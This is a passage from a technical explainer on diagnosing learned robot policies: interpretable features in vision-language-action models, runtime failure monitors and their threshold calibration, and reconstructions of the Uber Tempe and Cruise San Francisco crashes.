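A name shows only that a feature and a concept occur together. To test whether the policy acts through a decision feature, Ahmed and colleagues fixed it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value during simulated runs of OpenVLA. They then counted the share of steps in which the arm's action went in the named direction. These are four of the fourteen motion concepts they tested:

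| Task group and concept | Normal run | Feature fixed | Random direction fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, move along +y | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Object, move up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Spatial, move down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

For twelve of the fourteen concepts, the share rose from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. The shares for the other two, both downward movements, rose less. Fixing other features or random directions had little effect, so the results are good evidence that OpenVLA acts through the named features.

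The same test gave the opposite result in π0.5. Fixing the feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of such steps from 0.36 to 0.06, while fixing random features gave a share of 0.48. Ahmed and colleagues found that directions that predict a movement in π0.5 point slightly against the direction that causes it. Linear probes trained with labels showed the same reversal, so a fault in the naming rule can't explain it. In π0.5, a feature's name identifies the axis of movement, but you can't tell from it what strengthening the feature will do.

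### Detecting failures from named features

Many detectors output only a failure score. MIND also reports which named features produced the score. For each feature, it records whether the feature is on, how much of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was on, and how often it switched. A linear model weights these numbers, and the alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for three frames. The contribution of each number is

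wⱼ (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

where zⱼ is its current value, z̄ⱼ its average in successful runs and wⱼ its weight. Adding up the contributions for one concept shows how much that concept raised the score.

The table compares MIND with a similar detector that reads the full activations. It gives the AUROC for separating failed from successful runs and, in brackets, the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm.

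| Policy and task | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, pot and lid | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
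| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

In the first row, the AUROCs are effectively tied. MIND had half the false alarms, but that means about three instead of five in 88 successful runs. It also caught 99% of the failures instead of 95%, typically 10 steps after the run went wrong instead of 25. This result came from a decision-tree version of the detector, whose score doesn't split exactly by concept as the linear version's does. The main achievement is that a detector restricted to named features lost almost no accuracy.

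A physical robot arm either placed a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, or stacked cups. It failed in 11 of 19 attempts at the stove task and 14 of 22 at the cup task. The names given to features still fit on new attempts for 14 concepts in the stove task and six in the cup task. But the main detector was not clearly better than chance on either task. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator stopping failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, which left little of each failure in the recordings.

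A different version of the detector reached 0.84 on the stove task. It caught 8 of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, and raised one false alarm in eight successes. On the cups, the best version reached 0.70 and caught 8 of 14 failures. The researchers chose the candidate versions in advance, but these results are probably somewhat optimistic because they are the best among those candidates. The researchers did not hold any features fixed on the physical robot, so nobody has confirmed that the robot acts through the named features.

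A language model turns MIND's record into a short note about what went wrong. In simulation, the note had the failure type right for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. On the physical stove task, it was right for 3 of the 8 failures the researchers could score. Some features for holding the lid fired briefly even when the hand had never grasped it.

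### Did the gripper close too early?

Suppose an arm closes its gripper just short of a black bowl. The video shows this, but the miss could have at least two causes. The policy may have misjudged the bowl's position, or it may have decided to close the gripper too early.

Ahmed and colleagues separate these causes with two features, "gripper near bowl" and "gripper closing next". If the policy had misjudged the position, both should be on, because the network would represent the gripper as having reached the bowl. In their example, the closing feature is on and the near-bowl feature is off, so MIND reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. In one recorded OpenVLA failure with the black bowl, the alarm sounded 32 steps after the run went wrong. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl came on during the run.

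The evidence favours a premature decision but doesn't rule out a misjudged position. A feature can be named with a recall of only 5%, so its failure to fire may mean little. The naming rule also favours features that fire when the gripper is actually near the bowl. In a miss the gripper isn't near the bowl, so such a feature would tend to be off whatever position the policy had estimated. The researchers fixed only decision features, which leaves open whether the near-bowl feature affects the decision to close.

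An engineer could check the near-bowl feature's inactivity during the failure with a linear probe trained on the same concept. Shifting the bowl in the recorded images and running the network again would be a more direct test. If the feature activates when the gripper reaches the bowl's apparent position, it follows the policy's estimate of where the bowl is, and its inactivity during the failure becomes much stronger evidence.

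### Are most features memorised?

Named features help with diagnosis only if they keep their meaning in new situations, and Swann and colleagues found that most don't. They call a feature general if it fires at the same kind of event across many varied recordings, and memorised if it is specific to one recording, scene or narrow version of a task. They labelled 30 features by hand, then trained a classifier to sort the rest by how widely, how often, how strongly and for how long each fired.

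The classifier labelled 97.4% of features as memorised in π0.5 trained on LIBERO, and 99.55% in OpenVLA. It labelled 89.2% as memorised in π0.5 trained on DROID, a more varied collection of real robot recordings. Many memorised features still had a recognisable meaning, and some general ones clearly affected behaviour. When Swann and colleagues strengthened a feature for lining up a grasp, the arm hovered above objects without picking them up.

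Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features results from the method. The two methods differ in several ways:

| | Swann and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues (MIND) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the autoencoder | One average vector per time step | Each image patch, word and action separately |
| Number of features | At most the layer's width | Four times the layer's width |
| How features get their labels | A person inspects examples, and a classifier extends the labels | A fixed rule matches features to listed concepts |
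| What the test measures | How a feature fires across the training recordings | Whether a name holds in new runs |

The results conflict less than they seem to. In OpenVLA, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features (about 0.4%) kept a concept label at new starting positions, close to the 0.45% that Swann and colleagues classed as general. MIND shows that some useful general features exist, which is compatible with most features being memorised. Its other features aren't necessarily memorised, though, since they may represent concepts that aren't on its list.

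Swann and colleagues say they probably undercounted general features. One feature fired at the start of 73% of recordings, when the arm was in its home position, but the classifier labelled it memorised because it fired only once per recording. When they kept the words separate instead of averaging them, the features were harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer were general. This is only partial evidence against averaging as the explanation for the difference, because they still averaged all the patches of each image.

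MIND's test is also easier to pass in one respect, because its new runs took place in familiar surroundings. The π0.5 runs used the same tasks with the objects moved, and OpenVLA's unseen task came from LIBERO-Spatial, where all ten tasks share one scene. A feature tied to that scene could keep its name under MIND's rule and still count as memorised under the other definition. Applying both rules to the same autoencoder would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Before using named features in a new building, a team should test the names on recordings from that building.

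## Raising alarms while the robot runs

A runtime monitor checks a robot during a run and raises an alarm when something abnormal happens. The simplest monitors compare messages against fixed rules. Monitors for learned policies use the policy's activations, its planned actions or the camera images to estimate whether the robot is failing at its task.

### Missing messages, limits and motion

A camera that publishes 30 images a second should deliver one about every 33 milliseconds, so a monitor might raise an alarm after 100 milliseconds without an image. This catches crashed drivers, loose cables and overloaded networks, but not a camera that keeps sending the same image or a detector that publishes empty lists because the camera lens is dirty. Checking the age of each header stamp as well would have caught the warehouse planner acting on a detection that was 4.5 seconds old.

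A monitor can check how fast a value changes, as well as whether a value such as motor temperature exceeds a fixed limit. If a robot has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and its position estimate jumps two metres in a tenth of a second, the estimate must have been wrong before or after the jump. But an estimate that slowly drifts half a metre from the true position stays within every limit.

A third check compares the commanded speed with the measured speed, and might raise an alarm when they differ by more than 0.3 m/s for half a second, a delay that allows for normal acceleration. This would catch the heavily loaded delivery robot that couldn't overcome friction. If the measured speed comes from the wheels, though, the check misses wheel slip, which can only be detected by comparing the wheels with another sensor, such as the laser scanner.

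These rules need no training and almost no computing time, and an engineer can tell at once why an alarm sounded. But they can't detect a bad decision that the robot carries out perfectly. For example, when an arm closes its gripper just short of a bowl, every message arrives, every value is in range and the motors follow the policy's commands.

### A failure score learned from activations

*SAFE* (2025) introduced a detector of the same name that learns to recognise failing runs from the activations in a VLA's last layer. At each step, a small network g turns the activations e into one number, and the score adds up the results so far:

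sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The function σ keeps each term between 0 and 1. Five steps at 0.1 followed by three at 0.9 add up to a score of 3.2. A second version replaces the sum with a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps. Both versions need failed runs for training, but they need only a label for each whole run, not the moment it went wrong.

The researchers tested three VLAs on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and SimplerEnv. They also tested one of the VLAs on a physical Franka arm, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. On simulated tasks that the detector hadn't seen in training, its two versions averaged AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On unseen tasks with the physical arm, no method exceeded 0.64. The researchers suspect that failures in these more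 varied tasks have too little in common. The detector adds less than a millisecond per prediction.

LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would look perfect in tests like these. *SAFE* avoids this problem by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest.

SAFE's training also treats every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot grasped a carrot correctly and only dropped it later. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, developed a training method that looks for the part of the run that went wrong. It compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one and applies the penalty

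max(0, m − highest score in failed run + highest score in successful run)

If the margin m is 1 and the highest score is 0.7 in the failed run and 0.4 in the good run, the penalty is 0.7. Training reduces it by raising the failed run's highest score and lowering the good run's. A second penalty pushes the average score after a failed run's sharpest rise above the average before it.

Park and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, on VLABench (another simulated benchmark) and on a physical xArm 6 with eight tasks, using 200 successful and 120 failed runs. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. On unseen tasks, it was 83% and 89% for two VLAs on LIBERO, 71% on VLABench, and 91% and 97% for two groups of tasks on the physical arm. These figures are averages over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15%,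 20% and 25% of successful runs, which is more than many teams would accept.

On LIBERO, the alarms sounded shortly before the failure began, on average by 2% to 8% of the run's length, or 0.6 to 2.3 seconds in a 30-second run. In one of the same tests, a version of SAFE was late by 27% of the run's length. An AI model had marked when each failure began, and human raters agreed with it in 91% of their ratings. Some of the early alarms may be luck, because a false alarm counts as a success if the run later fails. Even so, the point where the score rises most sharply is a good place for an engineer to start the replay.

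### Distance from training data and disagreement between plans

Collecting failed runs is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for them by combining two scores. One measures how far the last-layer activations f are from those the policy produced on its training data:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations normally vary. Ignoring correlations, an activation 2 above its average adds 4/4 = 1 to the squared distance if its standard deviation is 2, but 4/0.01 = 400 if its standard deviation is 0.1. The monitor calculates a distance for each future action in the chunk and uses the largest as the score. It always starts from the same random numbers, so differences in the score come from what the robot observes.

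The other score compares overlapping action chunks. Suppose the unexecuted part of the old chunk puts the gripper at 30, 32 and 34 cm, and the new chunk puts it at 27, 29 and 31 cm at the same moments. The monitor divides the 3 cm difference by the 4 cm that the new plan covers, which gives 0.75. If the new plan covered 40 cm, the same difference would score 0.075. The monitor averages the result over three directions and then smooths it over time, giving each new value a weight of 10%. A single change of plan therefore has little effect, but a lasting disagreement takes about seven predictions to reach half its full effect.

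An alarm sounds if either score crosses its threshold. The distance score tends to catch a robot that keeps repeating a failed attempt, while the disagreement score catches jerky, indecisive motion. Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on physical manipulation tasks, including unfamiliar arrangements in which the task was still possible. They set the thresholds for a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

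| Task | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: good runs flagged | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 82% | 14% | 52% | 0% |
| Putting cubes in a drawer | 69% | 33% | 96% | 7% |
| Toy kitchen | 89% | 12% | 100% | 14% |
| Stacking T shapes | 66% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Toy mixer | 33% | 0% | 92% | 17% |

(The published figures for a sixth task, nesting cups, are identical for the two policies, which looks like a mistake.) Some of these percentages rest on very few runs. X-VLA rarely stacked the T shapes successfully, so after the researchers set aside 20 successes to choose the threshold, only about two were left to test for false alarms.

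The monitor added 1 millisecond to π0.5's prediction time of 77 milliseconds and 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136 milliseconds. It needs the policy's training data and about an hour of preparation. Seligmann and colleagues report alarm timing only as a score that also penalises false alarms, so the score can't be converted into seconds of warning. They say the monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction, because then neither the activations nor the plans look unusual.

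### Progress compared with successful runs

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use a linear probe to read from π0.5's activations how much of the task remains. The training labels cost nothing. In a successful run of length T, the share remaining at time t is 1 − t/T. During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's reading with the value expected from the average length of successful runs:

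score = share remaining according to the probe − (1 − t / average length)

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 120. A reading of 70% remaining gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is well behind schedule. A robot that is ahead of schedule never triggers an alarm.

On 600 simulated runs of six VLABench tasks, half of them failures, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91. With false alarms held at 5% of good runs, it caught 64% of failures by the end of the run but only 19% by the halfway point. On a physical Franka arm, with 20 runs of each of six tasks, the researchers measured how well the score separated the moments after a failure from normal ones. The AUROC ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. (They give the average as 0.78, but the six values average 0.72.)

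The method may miss failures that don't disrupt the task's normal progress. A robot can spill some coffee beans and still finish pouring on time, so the policy's activations may barely change. Putting the wrong object in the bowl could also look like normal progress. Any run that lasts long enough will set off the alarm, because the expected share keeps falling after the average finishing time. A plain timer would catch some of the same failures, but the comparison doesn't include one.

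### A vision-language model watching the camera

A vision-language model can answer questions about images, so a monitor can use one to judge from recent camera frames whether the robot is succeeding. In principle, this catches failures that the other monitors miss, such as picking up the wrong object. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes Sentinel, a monitor that needs no data from failed runs. It uses a vision-language model to check progress on the task and a separate method to detect inconsistent actions.

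The main drawback is speed. At each step, Park and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, the frames recorded so far and asked for a verdict. It took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with 0.001 seconds for their own detector. A mobile robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel about 3.5 metres in 2.3 seconds. Qwen's balanced accuracy on LIBERO was 71%, compared with 84% for their detector, but this may be partly because they flagged a whole run after a single "failure" verdict. If a model wrongly gives that verdict on 1% of frames, independently, it will flag 63% of successful 100-frame runs.

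Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Robometer, SAFE and their own probe on the same 600 simulated runs, so these results can be compared with each other but not with those from the other studies. Robometer is a vision-language model trained on robot videos to estimate progress. The detection rates are those reached when 5% of good runs trigger a false alarm.

| Monitor | Trained on failed runs | Caught by halfway | Caught by the end | Average time of first alarm | Time per check |
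|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 19% | 64% | 60% of the run | 0.03 ms |
| SAFE, summed score | Yes | 8% | 77% | 75% of the run | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE, recurrent network | Yes | 37% | 72% | 53% of the run | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer, as supplied | Yes, in other settings | 8% | 33% | 67% of the run | 550 ms |
| Robometer, retrained on these tasks | Yes | 34% | 72% | 56% of the run | 550 ms |

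No monitor is best in every column. The summed version of SAFE catches the most failures, but it catches them late, when the robot may already have dropped something. A team without failed runs can use the progress probe, though it detects fewer failures. None of these monitors uses named features to explain an alarm, as MIND does, so an engineer still has to find out what went wrong.

### Setting the threshold

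Each of these monitors produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using successful runs. Suppose a team records 99 successful runs and sorts the highest score from each. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th value from the bottom. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when sorted with the others. It exceeds the threshold only in places 96 to 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

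The argument does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the monitor is, so even a monitor that outputs random numbers gets the same guarantee. The guarantee applies only to false alarms in good runs, not to how many failures the monitor catches.

It's also an average over many possible sets of calibration runs. With 20 runs, as in the *VLA-FAIL* tests, the rule sets the threshold at the highest score, so a single odd run can raise it and hide real failures. An unusually smooth set of runs lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that a threshold set this way will flag more than 10% of good runs. Using two scores with separate thresholds can bring the combined false alarm rate to about 10% if each has a rate of 5%. Even with both effects, flagging 33% of the good drawer runs would be very unlikely.

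A threshold can also change during the run. Park and colleagues use

threshold at time t = average score at t + h × usual spread at t

The average and spread are calculated from some of the successful runs, and h is set using the rest. The resulting threshold allows larger swings in the middle of a task, when even good runs vary more. On unseen LIBERO tasks with one VLA, this method had a balanced accuracy of 89%, compared with 71% for a fixed threshold of 0.5. Seligmann and colleagues rejected time-varying thresholds because their drawer runs varied so much in length that the same time t could fall at different stages of the task.

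The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the new run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. A new task, a different building or evening light can break this condition. *SAFE* calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, and its detector exceeded the nominal false alarm rate on three of five benchmarks. Retraining the policy changes its activations, so a team should recalibrate after every update. Conditions also drift without any update, for example as a lens gets dirty. Checking a random sample of recent good runs each week would show whether the false alarm rate still holds.

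### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and fails in 30 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and falsely flags 5% of good runs will raise 27 real alarms and about 48 false ones (5% of 970). Only about 36% of its alarms will be real, and it will miss three failures.

Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching more failures. If the monitor caught all 30 failures, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 38%. If it flagged 1% of good runs instead of 5%, that share would rise to about 74%.

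Published tests rarely show this problem, because researchers include many failures to have enough to study. When π0.5 stacked blocks in the *VLA-FAIL* tests, 90% of the alarms were real, but about 60% of the runs failed. If only 30 of 1,000 runs failed, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 15% of the alarms would be real. Operators will probably start to ignore alarms if six out of seven are false.

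A team should therefore estimate its own failure rate before it chooses a threshold.

### Stop, slow down, ask or save

The right response depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Saving the rolling buffer uses only storage and upload time, so it can have a low threshold. Asking a person for help takes their attention, and stopping the robot interrupts its work. A team can set several thresholds for one score, so that a moderate value saves data and a high one also calls an operator.

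Slowing down gives people and software more time to react. It also shortens the stopping distance, which grows with the square of speed. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.1 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s but only 0.125 metres from 0.5 m/s. However, slowing down can cause trouble for a learned policy, because its training examples ran at normal speed. Seligmann and colleagues warn that even extra computing delay can push a policy into unfamiliar situations.

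The score can also help the robot choose a better action. Park and colleagues had a VLA propose several action chunks at each decision and executed the one with the lowest failure score. Success on LIBERO rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. Proposing several chunks takes longer, though. In the *SAFE* tests, producing ten chunks instead of one took about 1.5 times as long for one VLA and 2.2 times as long for another.

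Stopping a robot when an alarm is raised can be dangerous. A humanoid that freezes in the middle of a step may fall on somebody. A drone can't stop its motors in the air, and a delivery robot that halts on a level crossing is in more danger than one that drives on. An arm may drop its load if it loses power, or keep pressing on a trapped hand if it holds its position. The team has to decide in advance what state is safe at each stage of a task and how to reach it, for example by lowering the load first or driving to the edge of the road. The robot also needs a safe state to wait in when it asks for help, because the operator may take a minute to answer.

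These learned monitors shouldn't be the only protection for people nearby. Seligmann and colleagues say theirs offers no formal safety guarantee. A failed task is also different from a dangerous one, since an arm can put a cup in the right place and still hit somebody on the way. Emergency stops, speed limits and collision sensors have to work whether or not the monitor raises an alarm.

The robot should record the monitor's score, threshold and version along with its response. Otherwise, a stop that the monitor triggered looks in the recording like an unexplained decision by the planner or the policy.

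## Finding the cause of a failure

After an alarm, a complaint or an accident, engineers usually know what went wrong and roughly when, but not why. To find the cause, they trace the robot's behaviour back through the recording, then test their explanation by changing one thing and rerunning the software.

### Working backwards from the harm

1. Fix the moment of harm and measure all other times from it. The reported time may be wrong. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, studied failures of Volvo's driverless heavy vehicles, where staff often write the report after a truck has stopped, sometimes several minutes after the fault began. Their system searches the logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error.
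2. Check that the recording is complete for that period. Look for gaps in sequence numbers, missing topics and clocks that disagree. Without this check, a missing detection could mean that the detector found nothing or that the recorder lost the message.
3. Work backwards from the motion to the command, the plan, the perception output and the sensor data. Look for a stage that produced a wrong output from correct inputs.
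4. Compare the run with a good run of the same task and find the first point where they differ. Foxglove has a comparison mode that shows several recordings on one timeline. The forum post *Foxglove has agents now* uses it to compare a robot's position estimates before and after calibration. It's best to align the runs at a shared event, such as the start of the task.
5. List the rival causes, and write down what the recording should show if each one is true.
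6. Change one thing and run the software again. The failure should disappear when the suspected cause is removed and return when it is put back.

The predictions in step 5 matter because evidence that fits one cause may fit others equally well. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) gives an example of a simulated robot with two faults. Its heading gain, which controls how hard it steers back towards its route, was 0.2 instead of 2.0. It also lacked a speed cap, so it no longer slowed while turning.

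An AI agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 had to find the cause of a robot's failure from measurements, without seeing the code. It measured a top speed of 0.6 m/s on a long straight, which matched the rated limit, so it ruled out a missing speed cap as a cause and blamed the heading gain alone. But a later line of code also limits the speed, so the robot would have reached 0.6 m/s with or without the cap.

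A repair can succeed even when the diagnosis is incomplete. When the agent had access to the code, it repaired the same robot by correcting only the gain, and the robot then passed all 21 hidden test missions. The missing cap caused no failures by itself, but together with the low gain it raised the number of failed missions from 6 to 16. Engineers should therefore check whether a suspected cause explains the full extent of a failure.

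### Uber's crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had computed. This table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
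|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

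The car was travelling at about 39 mph (17 m/s) when it hit her, and the software had not ordered hard braking. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car covered nearly 19 metres in that second. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because its design didn't allow hard braking just to reduce the force of a collision.

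Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path the software predicted for her stayed out of the car's lane, so the planner had no predicted collision to avoid. These predictions were wrong because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Each time this happened, it treated a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The software also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failure.

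The recorded speeds allow a rough comparison of the effects of the braking delay and the wrong path prediction. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph even without the delay. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane.

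The limits also mattered. According to the NTSB's final report, the police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road. At that rate, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly, and the pedestrian was 22 metres away.

The logs showed that the sensors had detected the pedestrian and that the software had predicted her path wrongly. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but a communication delay left the data unclear on whether the slowdown had begun by then. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down until about a second before the crash, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme.

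Investigators can't learn from the driving log of a single trip why Uber had not noticed that its operators were distracted. The NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture. Uber could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and it had removed the second operator from its test cars.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then started moving again with her trapped underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which filed a redacted copy of the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

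| Seconds from the Cruise car's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
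| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The collision and the dragging had different causes. The car dragged the woman because its software classified the collision as a side impact and therefore ordered an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car to the edge of the road. If the software had classified the collision as frontal, it would have ordered an emergency stop.

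The collision detector calculated where the impact occurred from the object's tracked position just before contact. At that moment, the laser scanners it relied on had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and the tracked position was wrong. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it didn't need to move, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map.

Exponent ruled out another plausible cause, the software's failure to classify the pedestrian continuously before the impact. When responding to a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a pedestrian, so a correct label would not have changed its response.

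Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of the dragging and the map error a contributing factor. By its account, the car moved because of both errors, so correcting either would probably have kept it still. But if Cruise had corrected only the map, the side-impact error could have caused a similar accident on another street. Cruise describes this broader risk in its recall filing, where it warns that the car might pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

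In the independent analysis *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that such a system must tolerate map errors because they are inevitable. He also criticises the car for moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could assess the situation. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

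Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided it if it had started braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, when the pedestrian landed in its lane. But Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These two findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the car needed to start braking.

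Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. It assumes a person needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, which is more than the 2.9 seconds available. Koopman says the car could have avoided the impact by braking immediately. Investigators can use the log to determine when braking would have been sufficient, but not to decide whether a driverless car should be judged against a person or against what a computer could do.

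Exponent's engineers reviewed the recorded data frame by frame in Cruise's Webviz viewer. They relied on data and documents from Cruise and said they couldn't guarantee that these were accurate or complete. They did not review Cruise's safety culture.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people to examine the company's response. Its report, in the same Cruise filing, describes how evidence failed to reach the people who needed it. A clip available within minutes showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but not the dragging. The full video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but employees got no notification until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had been processed. Access logs recorded who had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs that showed the car had moved.

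### Replay, resimulation and simulation

"Replay" can mean several things, and they provide different kinds of evidence.

| Method | What happens | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a recording | A viewer displays the saved messages | What the robot measured, computed and did | It can't test a repair |
| Resimulation | Software processes the recorded inputs again | How changed software would have interpreted the same data | The surroundings don't react to new actions |
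| Closed-loop simulation | A simulator computes new sensor data after each action | How a whole run might have gone | The result depends on the simulator's model of the world |

Suppose a robot drives towards a box at 1.5 m/s and hits it after four seconds. An engineer feeds the recorded camera images to a new detector, and the planner now orders a stop after two seconds. This is good evidence that the repair works up to that point. But the recorded images still show the robot approaching the box for another two seconds, as if it had ignored the command. If the planner then starts an emergency manoeuvre, that isn't evidence of how the repaired robot would behave.

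Uber resimulated the Tempe crash by running the recorded sensor data through the September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version would have detected and correctly classified the pedestrian at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

The result for detection and classification is direct evidence, because the car's motion hadn't yet changed. The conclusion that the car would have stopped needs a further calculation, but the margin is large, since even under the old braking limits the car could have stopped from 45 mph in about 42 metres. The new software included many changes, however, so the test doesn't show which mattered. To find out, an engineer would have to apply them one at a time, starting with the change that kept an object's earlier positions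 after reclassification.

A resimulation becomes less valid the more the surroundings would have reacted if the robot had acted differently. In the Cruise crash, the Nissan had already hit the pedestrian by the time the Cruise car had to decide whether to brake, and braking earlier would hardly have changed where she fell. After the Cruise car hit her, though, her position depended on its motion, so the recorded data can't show what would have happened if it had braked differently from then on. Replaying the data could still show whether a corrected collision detector classifies the impact as frontal.

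### Why a replay can differ from the original run

Even unchanged software may behave differently when it processes the same recording again, often because the timing differs. In the earlier trace of the warehouse robot, a slightly faster detector would have made the robot stop 100 milliseconds sooner, and an office computer may well run the detector faster than the robot does.

Message order can vary too. If a position update and a detection arrive almost together, the planner may process either one first. Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues explain in *One Behavior, Out of Order* (2026) that this can make a ROS 2 application behave differently across runs and computers, even with identical inputs.

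Other differences come from new random numbers and from small rounding differences between processors, which can push a detection's score across the threshold.

A replay can differ from the original run because the recording can contain messages that a node never received. If the replay starts ten seconds before the failure, the object tracker also starts empty, whereas on the robot it already held minutes of history. An engineer should start the replay early enough for the software to build up the same state.

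Two recent methods remove much of the variation in timing and order. Huang and colleagues make each component read its inputs and write its outputs at predefined times, and their simulator runs existing ROS 2 applications without changes. *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) combines ROS 2 nodes into a single simulation routine, usually without changing their source code. It gave identical results on different processors in an artificial benchmark and with a real robotics system.

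A test can give identical results every time and still not match the original run. If it always processes the position update before the detection, it will never reproduce a fault that occurred because the detection came first. To reproduce that fault, an engineer needs to know the original order, which a trace of the robot's callbacks can show.

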